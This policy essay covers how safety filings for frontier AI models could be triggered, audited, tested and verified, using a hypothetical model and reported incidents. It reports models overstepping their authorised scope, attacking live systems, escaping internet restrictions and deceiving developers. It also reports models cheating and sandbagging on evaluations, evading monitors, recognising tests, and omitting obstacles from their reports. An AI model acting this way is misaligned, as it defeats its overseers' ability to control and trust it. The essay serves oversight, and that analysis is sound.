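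Belfield would start earlier, by having companies notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more dangerous, companies would have to submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities and risks, the company's security, and its plans for testing. Outside assessors could comment on the case. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A separate decision about release would follow, based on independent tests of the finished model.

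Belfield argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little work, because companies already plan such expensive training runs carefully. That seems right for an assessment the company would have written anyway, but requiring approval would also add a delay. He assumed in 2024 that only a few companies could do frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. If every long round of reinforcement learning on the same base model counted as a run, there could be many more runs.

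### Objections to early filing

The strongest objection to requiring a filing before pretraining is that nobody knows at that point what the model will be able to do. Belfield concedes this, so he wants to use the amount of computation to determine which runs need scrutiny. Before pretraining, the developer could not honestly claim that Heron will be unable to help a novice make a virus. It could claim that it will test for that ability at set points, that the weights will be secure if the ability appears, and that it will stop training if certain results come back. A regulator can judge these claims about the developer's plans without predicting what Heron will be able to do.

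Early evidence can also come from experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Small runs can miss abilities that appear only in larger ones, so they better support a safety case for the next step than one for the whole run.

Some evidence appears only once people use the model. OpenAI's existing tests missed the failures of its long-running model, which the company found while some employees were using it under supervision. It paused access, built new tests based on the failures, strengthened the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI, including that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. Nobody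 can check that claim about a new model before internal use begins, so requiring a complete safety case before then would require evidence that cannot yet exist. The developer could instead file a short case for a small, closely monitored trial and use the results to support wider use.

Early filing would also slow research. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Waiting for a regulator would add further delay. If a developer did six rounds of reinforcement learning a year, one after another, and waited 30 days for a reply before each, it would spend 180 days a year waiting.

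Developers have already accepted some delay. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, a delay it said was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI complains that it makes such choices without knowing whether its rivals are as careful, and argues that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. A legal duty to file could do the same for companies under one law, but not for competitors abroad. A month's wait before every round still seems excessive, because a regulator could read a notice and a short containment case while the work continued.

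### Changes after filing

A safety case can go out of date after the developer files it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, new uses, serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one, and discoveries that cast doubt on the original tests. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before it puts the changed model on the market. After an incident, it has a "reasonable" time, which could be anything from days to months.

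Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment more loosely, as a commitment to reassess every six months whether an update is needed. The Code waives the routine update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. It also waives the update for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the Code's full assessment.

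To use that exemption, the developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. The ways harm could occur must not be materially different, and the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks. The developer must also know of nothing else about the new model that could be expected to increase the risk. The exemption avoids long reports on harmless changes. The benchmarks are its weak point, because two models can get the same scores on short tests while one is far more persistent on long tasks, as OpenAI's internal model was. A regulator could reasonably insist on at least one long test before accepting the comparison.

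Buhl and colleagues would build an expiry date into the safety case itself. Their sketch allows for a year of better prompts and tools, and for additional training that uses up to about 10 per cent of the computation used in pretraining. If pretraining took 10^26 operations, the developer could use about another 10^25 before it had to write a new case.

Their sketch argues that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and these buffers suit it because they limit how much more capable the model can become. They suit Heron less well, because its case depends on safeguards. Someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less than 10 per cent of the original computation, and loosening a filter takes no training. Heron's case should therefore also expire when the developer weakens any safeguard it relies on.

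### One model and three triggers

Suppose Heron's developer sells the model only to a small group of customers and updates it twice. The table shows when the developer would have to file under three possible laws. The first requires a filing at the start of every large training run. The second requires one at the first internal use, and the third when the model gets its first outside customer. Both of these also require another filing whenever the users, the tools or the model change substantially.

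| Date | Event | Training run | Internal use | Outside customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Pretraining begins | File | | |
| 3 May 2027 | Reinforcement learning begins | File | | |
| 5 July 2027 | Employees start using Heron | | File | |
| 6 September 2027 | Twenty customers get access | | File | File |
| 8 November 2027 | First update: Heron can order laboratory supplies | | File | File |
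| 6 December 2027 | Retraining begins, using 12 per cent of the original computation | File | | |
| 17 January 2028 | Second update: the retrained model replaces the old one | | File | File |
| **Total** | | **3** | **4** | **3** |

The totals are close, so the choice of trigger affects what the regulator learns more than it affects the developer's workload. Under the training-run law, the regulator would never hear that Heron had gained the power to order supplies, which may be the most dangerous change. Under the outside-customer law, it would receive nothing for the first 238 days, including nine weeks in which employees were using the model. A law triggered only by general release would require no filing, because the public never gets access to Heron. Such a law could miss some of the most capable models, since developers tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous.

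It would probably be best for the developer to file a short containment case before each round of reinforcement learning, on 3 May and 6 December, and a fuller case before employees start using Heron in July. It would then revise the fuller case for the customers and for each update. Of these six documents, only the July case would need to be written at length from scratch. If the retraining had used 8 per cent of the original computation, it would have stayed within Buhl and colleagues' training allowance, and a notice might have been enough, provided the safeguards worked as well as before.

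### Open weights

All these arrangements depend on the developer being able to change or withdraw the model after filing, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. An expiry date would oblige the developer to write a new case, but copies that people had already downloaded would keep running regardless of its conclusion. Those people could also fine-tune their copies or add tools to them without telling the developer, so events that should trigger an updated filing would happen without one.

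The case filed before publication therefore needs much larger buffers. If better prompts and tools made Heron 20 per cent more capable each year, a one-year buffer would have to allow for a 20 per cent increase, and a five-year buffer for about 149 per cent. A limit on additional training would offer little protection, because the developer couldn't enforce it on strangers. The developer would have to assume that someone will remove the model's refusals and run it without a filter, and argue that the remaining danger is acceptable.

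A developer could offer Heron online for several months to gather better evidence, then file again before publishing the weights. Records of what users asked for and managed to do would help to show how dangerous the model was. They would be little help in predicting how people would use it without safeguards, so the developer would also have to try to fine-tune the model to be as harmful as possible and test the result.

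Delaying the publication of open weights also delays their benefits for researchers and for companies that need to run a model on their own machines. But a regulator can end a mistaken delay, while it cannot recall weights once they are published. This justifies an earlier filing deadline and a longer review for open weights than for online access, at least for models with abilities that would be dangerous without safeguards. The argument for delay is weaker if equally capable weights are already public, since withholding another model would then protect few people.

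## How the claims in a filing can be checked

A regulator could read the whole safety case for Heron, a hypothetical model, and still not know whether its claims were true. Heron's developer trained the model, chose the tests and keeps the records, so it knows the system far better than any official does. It also gains the most if the regulator accepts the case. The regulator therefore needs checks that don't rely on the developer's word. The easiest is to confirm that the required documents are there. Deeper checks need access to the developer's records, model and staff.

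### The writer's bias

In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned that people who argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar point about AI when he complains about the "epistemic effects" of safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues think he is repeating, perhaps without meaning to, an old debate in safety engineering.

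The bias can mislead honest people. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model one time in five. When the model fails, Heron's team suspects a fault in the set-up and runs the test again, up to three attempts in all. The team accepts the first pass, because a pass looks like the right answer. A dangerous model's chance of passing is then 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 per cent.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants developers to produce. They also reject Bowen and colleagues' claim that a 1997 British military standard lets developers stop testing once they have one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues are probably right about the standard, but a company with a release date could easily stop testing at that point anyway.

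Another check is adversarial review, in which someone is assigned to attack the safety case. The "dissent report" in OpenAI's September guidelines is an example. A critic inside the company will notice things an outsider would miss, but he works for the same employer and towards the same release date as the people he is criticising, and he can attack only what they show him.

The regulator could also require evidence against each claim. Before each test, the developer would write down which result would count against Heron. It would then list every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones. In the example above, the regulator would see two failures followed by a pass and ask what had changed. This works only if the list is complete, so somebody has to compare it with the developer's records.

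### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's self-assessment can lead it to reject its own model, as when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said on 28 September 2026 that the model had improved in some ways, such as "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. It also presents the decision as a trade-off, because OpenAI wanted the model to persist with hard tasks without exceeding what its user had allowed.

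OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model the day before its annual developer conference because its own tests gave an unwelcome result. This is real evidence that a developer can assess itself honestly. But it is only one decision, and OpenAI made it under unusual scrutiny, so a company that nobody is watching might decide differently. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into several outside systems, and that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published worrying results about the previous Astra model on the day of the decision.

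Outsiders also can't tell where "the bar" is. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults Jain had given for holding back GPT-6.1. The new model may well report more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, but OpenAI could also have lowered the bar. A regulator could find out from the test records for both models.

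### Reading the filing

The simplest check is whether the filing is complete. An official needs only the document and a list of what the law requires, and can find a missing security review or a hazard with no assigned owner in an afternoon. Some required details also help the official judge the evidence. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, for example, the developer must describe the access and resources it gave to its own testers and to outside ones. An official who reads that the outside testers had the model for three days can judge how far to rely on their results. However, checking that a filing is complete does not establish that its claims are true.

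A review of the argument goes further, because reviewers can find gaps such as the one in Heron's safety case, where a novice who asked forty innocent questions would never have triggered the safeguards. The reviewers need to understand AI and the hazard in question, but they don't need access to the model.

Reviewers can also find conclusions that go beyond the evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) claimed, based largely on alignment tests, that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. A reviewer would have asked whether some of the improvement came from the model hiding its faults better. Six days later, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every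 setting, and to tell readers to weigh the results together with the model's remaining failures, its awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. A reviewer could have asked for that warning before release without running any tests.

Reviewers have to take the evidence as given. If a developer writes that its filter stopped 97 per cent of attacks, reviewers can judge whether 97 per cent is enough, but they cannot check whether the figure is correct.

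### Auditing records and repeating tests

To check a test score reported in a filing, an auditor needs the raw logs, the transcripts, the program that scored them and a list of every run. The auditor can then look for discarded runs, altered scores and tests of the wrong version of the model.

Honest mistakes of this kind are common. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health test, 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. Models can also distort scores by cheating, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. An auditor can't tell from a score whether the model solved a task or cheated, so they have to read transcripts. This takes a long time when an agent works for hours. AISI has released a free tool, Transect, that helps people follow an agent's work and check their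 reading of it against the transcript.

The European AI Office could do such audits, at least for companies that have signed the Code. These companies must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and provide them on request. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. These duties don't clearly cover the scoring program or the complete logs, so a filing law should name both.

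An audit can't reveal what the developer never tested, and it depends on the records being genuine.

Repeating a test shows whether the result was luck or depended on some detail of the set-up. The people repeating it need the test questions, enough computing power, and exactly the same model. They can easily end up testing a different version, because companies keep updating models after release. OpenAI warns that the scores for older models in the Astra card may come from later versions than the ones it first tested.

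Repeating a test reproduces any flaw in it, such as questions that are too easy. The developer may also have trained the model on similar questions, in which case a high score is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. OpenAI guards against this in its jailbreak tests by taking half the attacks from an automated attacker that it did not use in training. AISI has found another weakness in standard evaluations, which limit how much computing power an agent may use. Raising the limit changes how capable the model appears, so repeating a test with a low limit would confirm a score that was too low.

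### New tests by outsiders

Outsiders who design their own tests can find dangers the developer didn't think of. They need much more from the developer than an auditor does, and the Code describes it in some detail. Evaluators, whether they work for the company or not, should receive:

- adequate access to the model, including where appropriate its written reasoning, its internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and the version with the fewest safeguards;
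- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help to run long tests, repeat them and fix faults.

The version with few safeguards matters because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If Heron refuses every question about viruses, its testers can't tell what it would do for someone who bypassed the refusals.

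Twenty business days, or four weeks, is long enough for most automated tests. In AISI's newest test of hacking skill, GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours for one successful run. Ten runs of that length would take about 18 days one after another, or less than two days side by side if the testers had enough computers. Four weeks is too short for a trial with human participants; the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment.

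A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the written reasoning of both. It may not retaliate against them for their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are valuable because evaluators who fear losing access have a reason to soften their criticism.

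#### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its public release show what an outsider can add. AISI gave the model a simulated security test with a defined set of targets and watched whether it attacked software outside that set. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Astra completed an attack on the software supply chain, in which the attacker corrupts code that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

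AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission beforehand, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

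These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Both sets of findings could be true, because a model might behave better on ordinary programming and worse in a hacking exercise. Skill may also explain part of the difference, since a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. But it can't easily explain all of it, because AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general. A regulator that had seen only OpenAI's tests would have thought the model had improved in the area that worried AISI.

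The results don't show what a customer could do with the product, because the classifiers were off, and AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. AISI based the evaluation partly on what it knew of earlier incidents, which helped it find related failures, but it calls detecting entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem. AISI published the results 25 days after the model's release. If the law required a regulator to accept the safety case before deployment, the regulator would need such results before deciding.

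#### Other outside tests and their dangers

Outside tests can also support a developer's claims. OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra was much stronger than Sol on easy, medium and hard hacking challenges, though neither model solved one of the hardest. In December AISI described a test in which models tried to take over a well-defended simulated company network with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

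That test also shows why someone should check the outside testers' work. An error in the simulated network gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI disclosed all this itself, and a regulator should require the same disclosure from everyone whose tests it relies on.

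Testing dangerous models is itself dangerous. In August AISI reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and Sol took two. According to OpenAI, AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under realistic conditions, and had disabled Sol's classifiers. The instructions had named the networks in scope. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has since changed its security. A law that gives outsiders access to models with few safeguards should therefore set security standards for those outsiders.

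### When a model recognises the test

Audits, repeated tests and new tests all assume that the model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. AISI considers this assumption the main limit on its Astra results, because the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. Such signs are hard to remove. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a closed environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of an operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures.

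In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a large reduction in models' scheming, but they also found evidence that the models behaved better because they recognised the tests. Some of the reduction may therefore not carry over to real use.

A developer that reports a low rate of misbehaviour in tests should also report how often the model recognised that it was being tested. Suppose Heron misbehaves in 1 per cent of test runs, recognises 80 per cent of the runs as tests, and always behaves well when it does. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 20 per cent of runs, so Heron misbehaves in 5 per cent of those. If it recognised 98 per cent of the runs as tests, the same 1 per cent result would mean that it misbehaved in half of the runs it did not recognise.

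Testers mostly use a model's written reasoning to estimate how often it recognises that it is being tested. The model may remark, for example, that a task looks artificial. OpenAI measures something close to this, which it calls "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. In September it revised the Astra card to stress that it counts only what the model writes down. The true rate may be higher than the measured one, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

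The written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI says that Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol had and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI told it to, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. However, a model that knows it is being tested could distort these reassuring results.

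The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring. thezvi concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. The evidence doesn't go that far, since a model can show more signs of recognising tests without recognising all of them. A regulator can still sensibly assume it, because a safety case that holds even if the model recognises every test doesn't depend on how often it does so, which nobody can measure well.

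Heron's awareness that it is being tested weakens some claims more than others. If Heron fails a task while trying its hardest, recognising the test makes no difference, though the developer has to show that it was trying. A filter works the same way whatever Heron believes. Awareness most weakens claims about what the model chooses to do, so a filing that relies on Heron's good behaviour needs evidence from outside the laboratory.

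### Inspecting safeguards in operation

Some of that evidence comes from watching the safeguards operate. An inspector with access to the live system can check whether the filter runs on every conversation, whether it is the version described in the filing, and how quickly people respond to alarms.

Response times are easy to overstate on paper, so an inspector could set off harmless false alarms without warning and time the response, as fire inspectors do with evacuations. When a model in training at OpenAI got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. A filing could truthfully have said that the company had an automatic alarm and staff able to stop a run, but only a drill or a real incident would have shown how long they took to stop it.

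Frontier AI companies already give outsiders some access to their internal monitors. A team at AISI attacks these monitors to find weaknesses. For a filing, the developer could let such a team examine the monitors that the safety case relies on.

Inspections miss rare failures because an inspector sees only a small part of what the system does. The safeguards may work better during an announced visit if the most experienced people are on duty. Inspections also reveal little about hazards that no safeguard was built to catch.

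### Comparison with later incidents

The regulator can also compare what the developer predicted with what happened. This requires predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and reliable reports of incidents. The Code helps with the reports by requiring signatories to look for serious incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers. Signatories must also investigate the causes, record any failures of their safeguards, and keep the documents for at least five years.

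Checking a developer's claims over time would show how far to trust its confidence. Suppose Heron's developer had made ten unrelated claims in earlier filings, each with 95 per cent confidence, and three turned out to be wrong. If its confidence had been justified, the chance of three or more errors would have been about 1 per cent. The regulator could reasonably give less weight to the next claim the developer made with 95 per cent confidence.

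Incident reports reveal a problem only after the harm has happened. A clean record may also mean only that nobody noticed the incidents, and legal definitions leave out some useful warnings. Kodama and Chen explain that in California, deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count as a reportable incident. This is fair to companies that test their models rigorously, but a regulator that wants to know about such behaviour has to ask for it in the filing.

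### Protected reports from staff

Employees may know things that logs may not show, such as that a manager cancelled a test or that the team stopped looking once it had a good result. The two OpenAI employees who warned their executives about poor monitoring before the July attack had information that any reviewer of a safety case would have wanted.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing risk when they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with similar duties who has the authority to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. The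 Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries of internal risk, is not among the listed recipients. However, Kodama and Chen note that general Californian labour law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of the law, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, to a government agency.

In Europe, signatories of the Code promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The Code's examples of what indicates such a culture include not retaliating against whistleblowers and telling workers every year about the company's whistleblowing policy. Kodama and Chen describe signatories as committed not to retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities, which is a little stronger than the Code's text. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive offers firmer protection than the Code. Since August 2026 it has covered reports about breaches of the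 AI Act, but only for employees whose contracts are governed by EU law, which will exclude many who work in San Francisco. The AI Office has an online form for such reports.

Whistleblower rules cost the regulator little and can reveal problems that every other check misses. But they only work if someone knows about the problem and is willing to risk their career to report it. Anonymity gives little protection in a team of five, where everyone can guess who complained. Employees can also be mistaken or have a grudge, so a report should lead to an audit rather than replace it.

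### One false claim

Suppose Heron's filing claims that the filter stops 97 per cent of attacks. The red team made 2,000 attacks. The filter blocked 1,700, missed 50 and crashed on 250. The scoring program discarded the crashes as faulty tests, which left 1,700 out of 1,750, or 97 per cent. But when the filter crashes in the real product, Heron's answer goes straight to the user. The filter therefore stops only 85 per cent of attacks, and five times as many get through as the filing claims. The people who wrote the filing did not know about the crashes, so they were not lying.

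| Check | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Completeness of the document | No. The red team's report is there, with a figure in every box. |
| Review of the argument | Perhaps. A good reviewer would ask what happens when the filter fails to give a verdict, but could not find the answer in the filing. |
| Audit of records and code | Yes, if the auditor gets the raw log, which lists 2,000 attacks where the report has 1,750. |
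| Repetition of the test | Not with the developer's scoring program, which would discard the crashes again. Yes, if the people repeating the test write their own. |
| New tests by outsiders | Yes, if they attack the finished product, since about 15 attacks in 100 would succeed where the filing predicts three. No, if they have only the version without the filter. |
| Inspection of the live system | Yes, if the inspector counts the crashes and looks at what users received. |
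| Comparison with later incidents | Only after somebody has obtained a dangerous answer and the developer has traced it to a crash. |
| Protected reports from staff | Yes, if an engineer who knows about the crashes also reads the filing, notices the mistake and trusts the channel. |

The audit would be the easiest reliable way to catch this error, because it requires only comparing two numbers. But if the red team's attacks had been too weak, an auditor would find nothing wrong with the records. Skilled outsiders might expose that problem within days by attacking the product.

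A regulator with limited staff could audit the records behind every filing and run new tests and inspections only for the claims that matter most. In Heron's case, those are the claims about how often the filter works, how quickly staff close a suspicious account, and how hard it is to open another one.

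## Who does the checking and who may read the filing

Many of the people with the skills to carry out the audits and tests already work for AI companies. A law could give the job to the regulator's own staff, a government testing institute, state-licensed private verifiers, or outside evaluators who work inside the company.

| Verifier | Expertise | Independence | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
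| Regulator's own staff | Good at law and at judging arguments, but AI specialists are hard to hire on public salaries | High, apart from political pressure | Whatever the law lets them demand | Slow if short of staff |
| Government testing institute | Good, and may include secret intelligence | High, but an institute without legal powers needs the developers' goodwill | Whatever each developer agrees to | Usually weeks |
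| Licensed private verifiers | Potentially good, since they can pay more | Doubtful if the developer chooses and pays them | Set by law or contract | Fast, if the market grows |
| Embedded evaluators | Good, and they learn how the company works | At risk from daily contact and dependence on the company | Potentially the best | Can spot a problem during training |

The evaluators who could see the most also depend most on the company, so a regulator would probably want more than one kind.

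### Government testers and their workload

Britain's AISI is probably the strongest government tester. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and by the end of that year it had tested over 30 models in two years. The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also runs other parts of the AI Act.

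The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress set aside no more than $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Lawmakers have proposed giving CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each model needs four weeks of testing by four teams of five people, one for each risk in the EU's Code of Practice. Each of the 20 releases would occupy 20 people for four weeks, for a total of 1,600 person-weeks a year. If a tester works 46 weeks a year, about 35 testers could do this. AISI has enough people for that, although many of them also do research.

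But releases aren't evenly spaced. Anthropic released three models between July and September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same period. If three models arrived in one month, the institute would need 60 testers at once. It would have to employ testers who would be idle in quiet months, shorten the tests, or make developers wait.

### Early access under the June 2026 order

CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a further voluntary process for "covered frontier models". Under this process, a developer can ask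 the government whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The government gets up to 30 days with the model before those partners do. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three. But the period ends when the partners receive the model, so officials could have more than 30 days before general release if the public receives it later than the partners.

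The order is mostly about models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it might not cover Heron, whose main danger is biological. But CAISI's agreements cover biology. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants compulsory reviews. He argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model before its release, extendable by another 30.

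Clearances do matter, because a tester who knows which groups are trying to make a weapon can better judge whether a model would help them. But the NSA specializes in electronic intelligence and computer security, so it would need to bring in biologists to review Heron. The bill also lets the developer deploy the model if the government misses its deadline, so models would reach the public without a finished review if the NSA had too few reviewers.

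### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed the most detailed American plan for private verifiers. Under a draft they released in June 2026, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers (DLA Piper, 2026). The bill they introduced on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give that task to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill would divide developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

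| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has at least begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report by deployment, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Register, publish a safety framework, have an annual audit of compliance with it, and send summaries of internal risk, every three months by default |
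| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Have a licensed verifier assess whether its precautions are adequate |

The assessment would cover more than the audit. If Heron's developer promised an outside test for biological risk in its framework, the auditor would check that the test took place. The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would also judge whether the test was good enough to find the danger. California's law lets a company comply by following a weak framework, and the assessment would close that gap for the biggest companies.

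The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each.

This could be a lenient standard. Suppose Heron brings benefits worth $10 billion a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. The average loss is $5 billion a year, so Heron passes. It would still pass if its developer refused to spend $1 million on a better filter that halved the risk. British law, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, would make the developer buy the filter. The verifier would also have to estimate Heron's benefits, which is a job more for economists than virologists. And the people who enjoy those benefits may not be the ones who bear the risk.

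#### Getting and losing a licence

To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its methods for correcting faults and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and must revoke it if the verifier departs seriously from the plan, loses its independence or fails to keep up with changes in the technology.

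A verifier also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This rewards careful work, but it also encourages verifiers to list every conceivable fault, which could make the serious ones harder to spot.

Supporters of the bill see competition among verifiers as a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, wants competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

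The bill makes verifiers accountable mainly through their licences. If a verified model causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the verifier for damaged property. People can sue over death or serious injury only for wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the rules is not guilty of wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it also means that a careless verifier risks little beyond its business.

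#### Access, reports and emergency orders

The developer must give the verifier prompt access to all the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs, including those for models used only inside the company. The verifier must report any serious limits on its access. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the wording after seeing a finished version. The developer has 14 days to say what it will correct, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether those corrections are enough.

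If the verifier concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for most other breaches. A person who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

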